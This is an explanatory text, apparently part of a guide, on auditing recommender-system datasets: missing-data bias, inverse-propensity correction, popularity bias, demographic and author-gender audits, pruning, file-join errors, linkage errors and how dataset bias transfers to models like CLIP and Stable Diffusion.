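Suppose two films are equally appealing, so that half of the people who notice either one watch it, and 20% of those viewers rate it. If the system shows the first film to 50% of users and 80% of them notice it, 4% of all users will rate it. If the system shows the second film to 5% of users and 40% of them notice it, 0.2% of all users will rate it. The first film gets 20 times as many ratings because more users were shown it and a larger share of them noticed it.

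*A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) distinguishes selection by the system from selection by users. This matters to an auditor because a company can record how often its system shows each item, but not all the reasons people choose one.

### Why the gaps are not random

Marlin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of missing data. Ratings are "missing completely at random" if the chance that one is missing does not depend on what anyone thinks of the items. Confusingly, they are "missing at random" if that chance depends only on ratings already in the table. For example, a system might show horror films only to people who had rated other horror films highly. Ratings are "missing not at random" if the chance depends on the missing rating itself, as when someone skips a film they would have hated. In the survey, 64.85% of users said their opinion of a song affected whether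 they rated it.

Missing ratings can bias the testing of a recommender as well as its training, because the test ratings usually come from the same log as the training ratings. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated this by filling in a MovieLens table with estimated ratings and then hiding about 95% of them. Ratings of four or five stars were 64 times as likely to stay visible as one-star ratings.

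They then compared two sets of predictions. One wrongly gave five stars to some items that users had rated one star, and the other made the same number of mistakes on four-star items. Across the full table, the average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars, so the second set was better. On the visible ratings alone, the estimated errors were 0.011 and 0.173, which made the first set look better because most of its mistakes were in hidden cells.

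### When recommendations become training data

A recommender learns from users' reactions to its earlier recommendations, which can turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose two equally good songs have 55 and 45 plays. Each day the system shows only the leading song, to 100 people, and 30 of them play it. After ten days the songs have 355 and 45 plays, and the leader's share has grown from 55% to 89%. A model trained on these counts would predict a strong preference for the leading song, although people would have played the other just as often if the system had shown it.

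The leader's share of plays grows because the system gives it an even larger share of the showings. If the system had divided the showings in proportion to past plays, the leader's share would have stayed near 55% on average, but the data still would not have corrected the original lead.

Mansoury, Duijvestijn and Mourabet (2023) describe this feedback loop in *Potential Factors Leading to Popularity Unfairness in Recommender Systems* and cite an earlier study that found it made recommendations less fair and less accurate over time.

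### Correcting an average with inverse propensities

If an auditor knows how likely each reaction was to enter the log, it is possible to correct for the gaps. This probability is called the propensity. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) compares showing someone an item to giving a patient a drug, since in both cases researchers see the outcome for only some of the possible pairs. Inverse-propensity estimation gives more weight to the kinds of pairs that rarely enter the log:

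corrected mean = (sum of each recorded value ÷ its propensity) / number of all cells

Suppose there are 200 user-item pairs. Users would give five stars in 100 of them and one star in the other 100, so the true mean is 3.

| | Liked pairs | Disliked pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Rating | 5 | 1 | |
| Propensity | 0.5 | 0.1 | |
| Expected recorded ratings | 50 | 10 | 60 |
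| Sum of recorded ratings | 250 | 10 | 260 |
| Sum after dividing by propensity | 500 | 100 | 600 |

The mean of the recorded ratings is 260 / 60, or 4.33. The corrected mean is 600 / 200, or 3.

A cell with value *v* and propensity *p* enters the sum with probability *p* and contributes *v*/*p* when it does, so its expected contribution is *p* × *v*/*p* = *v*. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) uses the same reasoning to correct a model's average prediction error.

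The correction fails if some propensities are zero. If a system never shows a film to a group of users, no weighting can recover how they would have rated it. Very small propensities also make the corrected mean unstable. If the log recorded each disliked pair with probability 0.01, it would contain one on average, and that rating would count as 100. There is a 37% chance that the log would contain none, and the corrected mean would then be about 2.5. If it contained two, the mean would be about 3.5.

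Schnabel and colleagues also test a self-normalized version, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cells. Its estimates usually vary less but have a small bias. In the original example, if the log happened to contain 60 liked pairs instead of 50, the basic method would give 3.5 and the self-normalized one about 3.2.

Neither version corrects for wrong propensities. If the auditor uses a propensity of 0.2 for disliked pairs when the true value is 0.1, the basic method gives 2.75 and the self-normalized one 3.67. Outsiders usually have to estimate propensities, since public collections such as MovieLens do not include them. A company may know how often its system shows each video, which is enough to correct viewing times. To correct ratings, it also needs to know how likely viewers were to leave a rating.

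A small random sample of ratings can help:

propensity of a rating = its share of recorded ratings × share of all cells recorded / its share of all ratings

In the example, 10 of the 60 recorded ratings are one star, the log covers 60 of the 200 cells, and a random sample would show that half of all ratings are one star. The propensity is therefore (10/60) × (60/200) / 0.5, or 0.1. In a simulation, Schnabel and colleagues found that even poorly estimated propensities never made results worse than using none. However, the simulated propensities depended only on the rating, as this formula assumes. Real propensities also depend on position, advertising and friends' advice.

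### Datasets with random or near-complete exposure

Some researchers have collected reactions to items that neither users nor an ordinary recommender chose.

| Dataset | Random or near-complete part | Ordinary part |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! R3 | 10 random songs rated by each of 5,400 users | 311,704 ratings from 15,400 users |
| Coat | 16 random coats rated by each of 290 people | 24 coats each person had looked at in a mock online shop |
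| KuaiRec | 1,411 users and 3,327 videos, with 99.6% of cells filled | 7,176 users and 10,728 videos, with 16.3% filled |
| KuaiRand | 1,186,059 showings of random videos to 27,285 users | 322,278,385 ordinary recommendations to the same users |

Yahoo! R3 came from the radio study by Marlin and colleagues. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for random songs than for songs that users had chosen to rate. About 1,700 user-song pairs appeared in both sets, and the two ratings for each pair generally agreed well, so people had not simply become harsher during the study. The random songs did not represent all music, because each already had at least 500 ratings.

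Archimbaud and colleagues compared how 2,361 of these users rated songs they chose themselves and songs picked at random. One-star ratings were the most common for self-chosen songs, followed by five-star ratings, which fits the survey finding that people often don't rate songs they feel neutral about. For random songs, each higher rating was less common than the one below it.

Schnabel and colleagues used the random ratings to test models trained on self-selected ones, where users chose which items to rate. Weighting the training data by estimated propensities cut the average squared error by 48% on Yahoo! R3, but only by 9% on Coat, which they had collected themselves. *Towards Robust Offline Evaluation* (2025) found a large gap on Coat between test results from self-selected ratings and those from random ones.

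Gao, Li and colleagues built the KuaiRand dataset by sometimes replacing a video in a user's ordinary feed with a random one, without telling the user. In *When Category Means Move*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared recommended and random showings for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos. On average, people watched 33.6% of a video's length when the system had recommended it and 13.3% when it was random. Zhang, Lu and colleagues attributed about 73% of this gap to longer viewing of the same videos, and the rest to the system showing some videos more often than others. The system probably matched videos to people who would like them, but the dataset does not record a video's position in the list, so the researchers could not test how much position mattered.

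The ordinary log was more reliable for identifying which kinds of video people watched longest. The rank correlation between the two sets' category rankings was 0.78, and seven of the top ten were the same. An auditor could therefore use the log to compare categories roughly, but not to predict how long people would watch a random video.

To build *KuaiRec*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2022) selected users and videos that already overlapped heavily, then spent 15 days inserting the videos each user had not yet seen into that user's feed. To see how missing data affect tests, they hid parts of the completed user-video table and ranked eight recommenders on what was left. When a user could accept any of several videos, the rankings changed even if the hidden cells were random, and changed more sharply when the visible cells favored popular or well-liked videos.

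*On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) examines whether ordinary tests rank models in the same order as tests on denser data. Agreement was measured with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. On MovieLens, where 51 users had judged extra films, the highest tau was 0.43, meaning the two tests ranked roughly seven in ten pairs of models in the same order. On KuaiRec, every version of the ordinary test gave a negative tau, from −0.17 to −0.59.

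One likely reason is that an ordinary test gives a model no credit for recommending a good video that the user never saw. But Parajuli and colleagues did not isolate the cause. They treated viewing times as ratings, which may have hurt some models, and could not split the KuaiRec data by date. Gao, Chen and colleagues also accept that the dense table leans toward popular videos, so it is an imperfect standard.

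### Popularity bias and how to measure it

In the MovieLens data used by Mansoury, Huang and colleagues, about 20% of the films have around 65% of the ratings. Popularity bias is the tendency of a recommender to favor already popular items beyond what users' own profiles show. Researchers measure it with popularity lift:

popularity lift = (average popularity of recommended items − average popularity of items in the profile) / average popularity of items in the profile

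Suppose 10% of all users have rated the average film in someone's profile, and 16.4% have rated the average film the system recommends to that person. The lift is 0.64. A lift of zero means the recommendations are, on average, as popular as the films in the user's profile.

A related measure, miscalibration, compares the genres in a user's profile with those in the recommendations:

miscalibration = sum over genres of *p* × log (*p* / *q*)

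Here *p* is a genre's share of the profile and *q* is its share of the recommendations. If someone who listens to 80% rock and 20% pop is recommended equal amounts of each, the result is 0.8 × log 1.6 + 0.2 × log 0.4, or about 0.19 in natural logs. The result is zero when the two shares match for every genre.

*Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (Kowald, 2025) summarizes experiments on music from Last.fm, films from MovieLens and anime from MyAnimeList. Each dataset had 3,000 users, split into equal groups by their interest in popular items. The table gives results for an algorithm that recommends items based on similar users.

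| Dataset and rating scale | Measure | Low interest | Medium interest | High interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last.fm (1–1,000) | Average error | 54.32 | 46.76 | 49.75 |
| | Popularity lift | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| MovieLens (1–5) | Average error | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| | Popularity lift | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| MyAnimeList (1–10) | Average error | 1.37 | 1.34 | 1.31 |
| | Popularity lift | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

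In all three datasets, errors were largest for users with little interest in popular items, and the same was true of the other algorithm Kowald tested. Compared with users with a high interest in popular items, their error was 11% larger on MovieLens but only about 5% larger on MyAnimeList.

Popularity lift followed the same pattern for films and anime but not for music. Kowald attributes this to people playing the same artists repeatedly, while the measure counts each artist only once per user. In the earlier *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation* (2019), Kowald, Schedl and Lex instead suspected the much larger number of items, since their Last.fm data contained 352,805 artists. They also found that listeners with medium interest in popular music got the most accurate recommendations, perhaps because those listeners had the longest listening histories. History length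 would not explain why the low-interest group did worse than the high-interest group, since their histories were similar in length.

Whether an auditor sees the problem can depend on how they group users. Mansoury, Duijvestijn and Mourabet found that users who liked unpopular films had the highest lift with every algorithm except random recommendation. When they regrouped the same users by interest in unpopular genres, the disparity disappeared. Many people who like unpopular films like unpopular comedies and dramas, and comedy and drama are the most popular genres.

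### High ratings, popular items and quality

Popular items often have higher ratings as well as more of them. Mansoury, Huang and colleagues found this in four datasets and tested its effect by changing the most popular items' highest ratings to the lowest (from five stars to one on MovieLens, for example). Each item kept the same number of ratings, but the algorithm recommended a wider range of items and spread its recommendations more evenly. High ratings therefore add to the advantage that popular items already get from having more data.

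A gentler change replaced each rating with its percentile among the ratings for the same item. A four-star rating then counts for less on a film that most people loved than on one that most people disliked. For one algorithm on MovieLens, this increased the share of films recommended to at least one user by 48% and reduced a measure of ranking accuracy by 7.6%.

These results are also compatible with an objection to the idea of popularity bias, which is that popular items may simply be better. Good films attract more viewers and earn higher ratings, so a system that recommends them may be serving its users well. Popularity does help predict what people will watch. In the tests by Mansoury, Duijvestijn and Mourabet, 18.6% of recommendations were correct when everyone got the ten most popular films, compared with 18.3% for one personalized algorithm. But another personalized algorithm reached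 31.5%, so it was possible to predict individual taste much better than popularity alone did.

When Mansoury, Huang and colleagues lowered the ratings of popular items, accuracy fell. The change may have removed real information about quality, but they point out that the test data also favored popular items, which could also explain the drop. Accuracy on an ordinary log cannot distinguish between these explanations. An auditor would need to show popular and obscure items to the same people equally often, in similar positions, and compare their reactions.

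## Auditing a recommender dataset

Few auditors can run such an experiment on someone else's platform, so most start with a public dataset that others have already filtered and merged with other data. The audit has to cover both the users whose tastes the system learns and the authors, musicians or restaurant owners whose work it recommends.

### Why researchers chose the data

Researchers reuse a small number of recommender datasets. *Annotation Practices in Societally Impactful Machine Learning Applications* (Sav, Demetriou and Liem, 2023) reviewed 100 highly cited papers from the previous five years. MovieLens appeared in 33 of them, Amazon data in 16, and Last.fm and Yelp in 10 each. In 86% of the papers, none of the data came from human annotators. Most of it consisted of ratings and transactions that companies had released, so an auditor usually has to ask what a platform showed its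 users rather than what instructions annotators received. The review covers only papers that mentioned supervised learning, so the shares may differ across the field.

Few researchers explain their choice of dataset. *FINALLY* (Owie, 2026) cites an analysis of all 58 full papers at RecSys 2024, the field's main conference. Only 8 explained why their datasets suited the experiment. The other researchers may also have had good reasons, but an auditor would have to work out independently whether the data fit the intended use.

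A dataset should fit the service where a company plans to use the model, because the way ratings were collected can affect them. *Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML* (Winter, 2025) reports that the makers of MovieLens encouraged new users to rate popular films until they reached a minimum number. A user's first ratings therefore partly reflect a sign-up screen, and the company's service may have nothing similar.

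A dataset's name also does not identify the exact data behind a result. Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026), in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, examined 517 papers and found that similar names can refer to different procedures for splitting data. The auditor should record the dataset's release, every filter and the exact split.

### Who the users are and how well the system serves them

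MovieLens-1M covers 6,040 people who joined the MovieLens site in 2000 and rated at least 20 films each. It records an age bracket, an occupation and one of two genders for each person, and has far more men than women. Last.fm 360K lists the favorite artists of 358,868 users of a music service. Of these users, 67% are male, 24% are female and 9% gave no gender. Women are therefore 26% of those who gave a gender, but could be between 24% and 33% of all users. Age is missing for 20% of users.

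These counts do not show whether women get worse recommendations. Ekstrand and colleagues tested this in 2018 and found differences in accuracy between men and women in both datasets. Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson (2021), in *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness*, repeated the test. They hid 20% of each test user's items, trained a recommender on the rest of the data, and checked how high it ranked the hidden items. Their main measure was NDCG, which in its simplest form is:

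NDCG = (sum over hidden items of 1 / log₂(1 + position)) / (the same sum for a perfect ranking)

Suppose the system hides two films. If it ranks them first and third, the sum is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. A perfect ranking would give 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so the NDCG is 0.92. If it ranks them second and seventh, the NDCG is 0.59.

Neophytou and colleagues found lower NDCG for women in both datasets, but on Last.fm, two other ranking measures showed no significant gender difference. Last.fm users from countries with many users got better recommendations, but users from richer countries did not consistently do better than those from poorer ones.

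The choice of age bands affected what researchers could detect. Ekstrand and colleagues used uneven bands, some with very few people. When Neophytou and colleagues divided Last.fm users into bands of roughly equal size, recommendation accuracy fell steadily with age.

Part of the explanation may be how much people used the service. Neophytou and colleagues built a model to predict each user's NDCG, and usage was the strongest predictor, ahead of age, gender and country. They also sorted Last.fm users into seven bands by total plays:

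| Group | In the lowest usage band | In the highest usage band |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 13% | 16% |
| Women | 16% | 11% |
| Aged 19–20 | 8% | 18% |
| Aged 34 and over | 24% | 9% |

People who play more music give the system more to learn from, but poor recommendations may also lead people to stop using the service. If so, comparing only men and women with similar usage would hide part of the harm. It is better to report the gap both overall and among users with similar usage, and to say that data from a single point in time cannot show which came first.

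### Who made the items: an audit of author gender

Ekstrand and Kluver (2019), in *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation*, examined the other side of a recommender. They wanted to know how often women wrote the books that people rated, and whether recommendation algorithms changed that share. A journal version followed in 2021; the figures here come from the 2019 version. None of the rating datasets recorded authors' gender, so they had to link several sources:

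1. They took ratings and other interactions from Amazon, the reading community BookCrossing and the book site GoodReads.
2. They used ISBNs, the numbers that identify editions, to connect each book to records from the Library of Congress and Open Library.
3. They merged editions of the same work, so that a hardback and a paperback counted as one book.
4. They looked up the first author's name in VIAF, a directory that combines records from libraries around the world.
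5. They accepted the gender in VIAF if all matching records agreed, and marked it "ambiguous" if they conflicted.

They chose library records because they objected to guessing gender from names or faces. But VIAF listed only "male", "female" or "unknown", so the audit leaves out or misgenders nonbinary authors. Many books also dropped out along the way:

| Result for each book | Library of Congress | Amazon | BookCrossing | GoodReads |
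|---|---|---|---|---|
| No matching book record | – | 46.2% | 16.7% | – |
| No author listed | 15.6% | 7.1% | 4.7% | 53.3% |
| Author not in VIAF | 6.0% | 6.7% | 5.7% | 2.7% |
| Gender unknown or ambiguous | 25.6% | 11.2% | 15.1% | 8.8% |
| Man | 40.8% | 20.0% | 34.3% | 21.9% |
| Woman | 12.0% | 8.8% | 23.6% | 13.2% |
| **Women's share where gender is known** | **22.7%** | **30.6%** | **40.7%** | **37.7%** |
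| **Women's share of interactions with those books** | – | **38.9%** | **45.7%** | **48.2%** |

Women wrote 37.7% of the GoodReads books with a known author gender, but their books received 48.2% of the interactions. The figures differ because the first measures the catalog and the second measures what readers did with it.

The missing links leave much more room for error. On Amazon, 71.2% of books have no usable data on the author's gender. If men wrote all of them, women's share of the collection would be 8.8%, and if women wrote all of them, it would be 80%. Neither extreme is realistic, but Ekstrand and Kluver say they do not know whether the unlinked books are more often by women or by men. An auditor could narrow the range by checking a random sample of unlinked books for authors' own statements about their gender.

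Next, they chose 1,000 users from each dataset who had rated at least five books with a known author gender, and generated 50 recommendations for each. The table shows women's average share when the algorithms treated every interaction as a sign of interest:

| Dataset | Users' own profiles | Recommendations, across four algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 39.4% | 36.5% to 40.1% |
| BookCrossing | 41.0% | 39.3% to 45.4% |
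| GoodReads | 44.8% | 42.2% to 49.1% |

On average, the algorithms stayed fairly close to what people already read. Results were less even when the algorithms learned from star ratings. On BookCrossing, one algorithm gave women a share of only 28.6%, but it was barely personalizing, since it recommended only 69 different books across all 1,000 users.

Averages can hide what happens to individual readers. An algorithm that gave everyone the same list with 40% of the books by women would match the average profile while ignoring each person's taste. Ekstrand and Kluver therefore estimated how strongly each user's profile affected that user's recommendations:

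log-odds of women's share in recommendations = *b* + *s* × log-odds of women's share in the profile

The log-odds of a share *p* is log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). If *s* is 1 and *b* is 0, the recommendations have the same share of books by women as the reader's profile. If *s* is 0.5 and *b* is 0, a reader whose books are 80% by women gets recommendations that are about 67% by women, and a reader at 20% gets about 33%, so both sets of recommendations are closer to an even split than the profiles are. For most algorithms that learned from interactions, *s* was above 0.5. Algorithms that learned from star ratings had lower values of *s*. Their values of *b* were negative, so they recommended more books by men than by women to someone who read both equally.

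Ekstrand and Kluver also reordered the lists so that they had roughly equal numbers of books by men and women. For algorithms that learned from interactions, the better of two methods reduced accuracy by 1.7% to 8.0%, and the simpler one by 4.4% to 15.4%. They did not claim that an equal split was the right target, or that any of the shares they found was too low. Judging whether a share is too low requires a reference population. The Library of Congress is only a rough guide to what publishers produce, and it doesn't show how many women tried to get published.

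### How pruning changes who is studied

Before training a model, researchers often remove users with few interactions, a step called pruning. In a 20-core dataset, for example, every user has at least 20 interactions. Pruning makes the table of users and items less sparse and speeds up computation. Mancino and colleagues found that such minimum-activity filters dominate the preparation of recommender data.

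Pruning can remove many users from a dataset while keeping most of the interactions, so an auditor who checked only the size of the file would miss most of the change. Winter cites work by Beel and Brunel in which 20-core pruning kept about 95% of the interactions but removed up to 42% of the users.

Pruning can raise a test score without improving the recommender. Suppose 42% of users are light users, with an average accuracy score of 0.05, and the rest average 0.15. The average for everyone is 0.108. If a researcher drops the light users from the test, the average rises to 0.15.

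Winter tested the effect of pruning on five datasets: MovieLens, Yelp, two Amazon collections and Gowalla, a record of places people visited. She set the minimum number of interactions per user at 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and trained eleven algorithms on each version. As few as 2% of users remained in some datasets. Traditional algorithms scored higher when she pruned both the training and test data, but most of that advantage disappeared when she tested them on unpruned data. Every algorithm did worse on unpruned test data as she pruned more of the training data.

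Winter did not report users' demographics, but the Last.fm figures suggest which users pruning would remove. Women make up about 26% of Last.fm users with a known gender. Removing the lowest of the seven usage bands would barely change that share, but keeping only the highest band would reduce it to about 20%. Keeping only the highest band would also retain 18% of users aged 19 and 20, but only 9% of those aged 34 and over. These figures are approximate because Last.fm usage counts total plays, while pruning usually counts distinct items. Even so, an auditor should count each group before and after every filter to detect such changes.

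### Checking that the files fit together

Modern recommender datasets often consist of several linked files. HuggingBench, for instance, is a benchmark for recommending AI models, datasets and apps on the website Hugging Face. It contains 1,065,220 likes from 38,624 users for 25,080 items. It also has four knowledge graphs, which are files that record relationships, such as one model being a modified version of another.

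Podstawski (2026), in *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark*, organized an audit of HuggingBench into six groups of checks:

- **Splits:** Do any likes appear in more than one of the training, validation and test sets?
- **Copies:** Do different versions of the same data agree?
- **Joins:** Does an item's number refer to the same item in every file?
- **Features:** Could any recorded fact about an item reveal likes from the test set?
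- **Protocol:** Do the models beat random guessing, and do they train for long enough?
- **Shortcuts:** Can a simple program find the answer in the text supplied with the task?

The splits passed because no like appeared in more than one of them. The worst fault was in the joins. HuggingBench provides the likes in six sets of files that each number the items differently, with no key for translating between them. Recommenders that use a knowledge graph match items by number, so item 17166 in the likes is treated as item 17166 in the graph. In three of the four graphs, these matches were wrong for all or nearly all items.

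One language model, SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, had the ID 17166 in the likes data but 366541 in one of the graphs. A recommender that matched them by ID would ignore the 153 facts about that model and use a single fact about an unrelated app instead. Each set of files passed 34 routine checks, such as whether the IDs were unique and within range, but Podstawski found the error by comparing names.

After he corrected the numbering, every method that used these graphs improved by between 4% and 73% on Recall@10, the share of a user's hidden likes that appear among the top ten recommendations. The correction also reversed 10 of 27 comparisons between combinations of methods and graphs.

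The error especially hurt recommendations of obscure items. In one test, for items with one to four likes in the training data, the recommender found 0.4% of hidden likes before the correction and 2.0% after it. For the most popular items, the share rose only from 14.8% to 15.5%. An auditor who measured popularity bias with the faulty files might have blamed the algorithm for a problem that came partly from the numbering.

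Podstawski also found a possible leak in HuggingBench. Its source data include each item's total likes at the time of collection, which may count likes later placed in the test set. Using these totals did not improve predictions in the one model he tested, but he recommends that dataset makers drop them or recalculate them from the training data.

The same risk arises when researchers combine different releases of a dataset. Podstawski compared two releases of Amazon-Book and found that only 32 of 24,915 items had the same number in both. Each release worked by itself, but a program that mixed their files would connect most books to the wrong facts without an error message.

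### How linkage errors create findings

A mistake in matching names can create a difference between groups if it affects one group more than another. Suppose an AI assistant recommends 20 of the 100 restaurants listed in a directory and 20 of the 100 that are not. The auditor's software recognizes 18 of the listed restaurants in the answers, but only 12 of the unlisted ones, perhaps because their names have more spelling variations. The odds ratio compares the odds of a recommendation in the two groups:

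odds ratio = (18 / 82) / (12 / 88) = 1.61

The true value is 1, meaning no difference, but the result makes it look as if being in the directory helps.

In a similar case, *Invisible to the Machine* (Pitenin, 2026) tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity were more likely to recommend venues in the Foursquare directory. The August 2026 audit covered 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars in two areas of Bali and 2,208 answers from the four systems. The odds ratio was initially 1.70, a statistically significant advantage for venues in the directory, but fell to 0.84 after Pitenin corrected errors in matching names.

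The corrected figure has a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 1.13, which includes 1, so the audit found no clear association in either direction and does not show that a Foursquare listing hurts a restaurant. The apparent advantage arose because the original software had made more mistakes with venues that were not on Foursquare.

An auditor's data collection can also cause a false finding. In Pitenin's data, venues with listed opening hours seemed much less likely to be recommended, with an odds ratio of 0.54. But he had added 70 venues to the list because the assistants had mentioned them, and his lookup had not requested their opening hours. Venues that the assistants were almost certain to have recommended therefore had no hours in the data. The result remained statistically significant after a correction for testing several factors, because such corrections account for chance, not faulty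 data.

Norly, a company that sells tools for improving businesses' visibility to AI systems, funded and ran this audit. It published the plan in advance, and the Foursquare result did not support the effect the study was partly designed to find. Pitenin also checked the matching on a sample of 100 mentions and estimated that 98% to 99% of matches were correct. An overall rate is reassuring only if the errors are spread evenly across the groups being compared, so an auditor should estimate it separately for each group.

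### What a platform's published output can show

Outside auditors usually cannot see the data behind a commercial recommender, although EU law gives some researchers a way to access it. In *Auditing Yelp's Business Ranking and Review Recommendation Through the Lens of Fairness*, Singhal, Pacheco and colleagues (2025) used only what Yelp already displayed. For ethical reasons, they did not create accounts or write reviews.

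Yelp's software moves some reviews to a less visible "not recommended" section. Singhal and colleagues compared 178,747 of these with 707,658 recommended reviews. Recommended reviews came from people with a median of 24 reviews and 21 friends, compared with two reviews and no friends for the others. The pattern held after the researchers accounted for length, spelling, sentiment and the likelihood that a review was fake. Each additional review a person had written was associated with about 5% higher odds that Yelp recommended their review.

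This pattern is consistent with Yelp penalizing new users, but does not prove it. Yelp says it considers reliability, and a reviewer's history may be evidence of reliability. People whose reviews are hidden may also stop writing, which would keep their counts low. Singhal and colleagues could not tell which reviews came from the same user, so the medians count prolific reviewers many times.

For the second part of the audit, they recorded Yelp's restaurant rankings in nine US cities twice a day for 15 days. They measured how much attention a position was likely to bring:

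exposure = 1 / log₂(1 + position)

A restaurant in first place got an exposure of 1, one in third place got 0.5 and one in fifteenth place got 0.25. A restaurant that did not appear in a ranking got 0 for that ranking. The audit then compared restaurants in "hotspots" (clusters of at least six restaurants close together) with the rest.

Restaurants in hotspots had average exposure 0.023 higher than those elsewhere, after accounting for star ratings, number of reviews and amenities. A restaurant would gain about that much by moving up from 31st place to 21st. The association appeared in all nine cities, but location and the other factors together explained only about 8% of the variation in exposure. Hotspots may also attract more searches or have restaurants that are better in ways star ratings don't capture.

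Singhal and colleagues also tested whether hotspots were in richer and better-educated neighborhoods, and concluded that in Chicago they were. But in their model, being in a highly educated neighborhood multiplies the odds of being in a hotspot by about three million, which is not credible. An estimate that large usually means there are too few distinct neighborhoods to separate one factor from another.

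An audit that starts from published rankings or recommendations also misses whatever they leave out. Yelp showed only a limited number of pages, so the audit covered 271 to 353 restaurants per city. Pitenin listed all venues on Google in the two areas, and 85.6% of them were never recommended in any answer. Even among venues with at least 50 Google ratings, 72.6% were never recommended.

### What simulated users and causal metrics add

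Auditors can learn more by controlling a system's inputs. In a sock-puppet audit, a program poses as a user and records what the platform shows. Two simulated accounts could have identical histories and differ only in stated gender, so a consistent difference in their recommendations would be due to gender. Real users of different genders also differ in age, habits and past recommendations, which makes the effect of gender harder to isolate.

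Pitenin used a simpler version without accounts or histories. He wrote 96 questions from invented people, such as a remote worker looking for a quiet café or a couple planning a date, and sent them to the assistants repeatedly, which was essential because the same question often produced different answers. Two answers to the same question had an average overlap (the number of venues in both divided by the number in either) of only 0.22 to 0.45, depending on the assistant. An auditor who asked once as a man and once as a woman could easily mistake this randomness for discrimination.

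Simulated users also behave only as the auditor imagines. Pitenin cites a review by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, who found that such audits often depend on arbitrary, undisclosed design choices. For instance, an account that clicks on everything may get recommendations that no real person would see. Accounts that post ratings or reviews can affect real businesses, so Singhal and colleagues avoided using such accounts.

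Auditors can use causal metrics to state precisely what question such an experiment addresses. In *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024) ask the auditor to specify what to change, which outcome to observe, and how to turn that outcome into a number. They use this approach to measure how much control users have over their recommendations.

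One measure, reachability, is based on the highest probability of seeing a particular item that a user can achieve by changing their own ratings:

reachability = maximum over the user's possible ratings of *P*(system recommends the item | user gives those ratings)

If someone who has been shown only pop music can raise their chance of seeing a certain jazz album from 1% to at most 3%, the system gives them little control. Another measure, stability, is how much a user's recommendations change when other people change their own ratings. A seller with fake accounts can more easily manipulate a system with low stability.

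The two goals can conflict. Sharma and colleagues compared a standard recommender based on matrix factorization, which represents users and items as short lists of numbers, with a deep recurrent network, which accounts for the order of ratings. The standard system gave users more control over their own recommendations but was more sensitive to other people's ratings. Counting the users or items in the training data would not have revealed this difference. Calculating the measures requires access to the model or the ability to test it many times, so a company's own auditors can use them more easily than outsiders can.

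### An order of checks

The checks on files and links should come before any demographic count, because a bad join can change every later result.

1. Record the release, the intended use, and what the platform showed users when it collected the data.
2. Compare item names across files, look for overlaps between the splits, and check whether any feature includes test data.
3. Check a random sample of links by hand for each group, and report how many records have no link.
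4. Count users by group before and after each filter, including those with missing labels.
5. Count the makers of items by their share of the catalog, of interactions and of users' profiles.
6. Compare accuracy across groups on unpruned test data, both overall and among users with similar usage.
7. Compare each user's profile with the recommendations that user receives.
8. If only the platform's output is available, list everything it could have recommended, repeat each query, and change one characteristic at a time.

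## How much of a dataset's bias reaches the model

People audit datasets largely because they expect models to reproduce what is in them. If few of the engineers in a set of pictures are women, an image generator trained on it should draw few female engineers. Researchers have tested this expectation by comparing datasets with the models trained on them, and by changing the data and training again. Changing the data gives better evidence that the data caused the model's behavior.

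### The LAION-400M transfer study

Girrbach and colleagues used their gender labels for LAION-400M to make the largest comparison of the first kind. They took social categories such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner" from two published lists, and kept those that appeared at least 100 times in the dataset (2,261 from one list and 356 from the other). For each category they calculated:

- **Dataset bias:** the share of images showing women, among images that had the category in their caption and showed only women or only men.
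- **Bias in CLIP:** how much closer the category's name was to pictures of women than to pictures of men, using CLIP's similarity scores.
- **Bias in Stable Diffusion:** the share of women in about 100 generated images, from prompts such as "A picture of a sailor". They kept only images that showed one person of clear gender.

The formula for CLIP is:

*d* = (average similarity to images of women − average similarity to images of men) / standard deviation of all the similarities

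If "sailor" has an average similarity of 0.20 to pictures of women and 0.22 to pictures of men, and the standard deviation is 0.02, *d* is −1. A *d* of zero means the two averages are equal.

They then fitted a straight line that predicted each category's model bias from its dataset bias.

| Model | Correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, tested with pictures from LAION-400M | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| CLIP, tested with two other picture collections | 0.75 and 0.80 | 0.57 and 0.64 |
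| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

The CLIP figures in the table come from the longer list of categories. The fit was weaker for the shorter list, probably because it has more adjectives, which often describe things other than people. Fitting curves instead of straight lines raised R² by only one to three percentage points. Some of the remaining variation may come from indirect associations, in which a word takes on the gender skew of words that often appear with it.

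The results for race were inconclusive, because too few captions combined a category with people who were not white.

### What R² does and does not measure

An R² of 0.64 means that a straight line accounts for 64% of the variation in model bias between categories. It does not mean that balancing the data would remove 64% of the bias. Suppose a generator produces these results:

| Occupation | Women in the training images | Women in the generated images |
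|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 10% |
| B | 50% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 90% |

A straight line fits these figures perfectly, so R² is 1, yet the generator has doubled each occupation's distance from an even split. R² would also be 1 if the generator had drawn 20 percentage points fewer women for every occupation. An auditor can use a high R² to predict which categories will be most skewed, but needs the line's slope and intercept to predict how skewed they will be.

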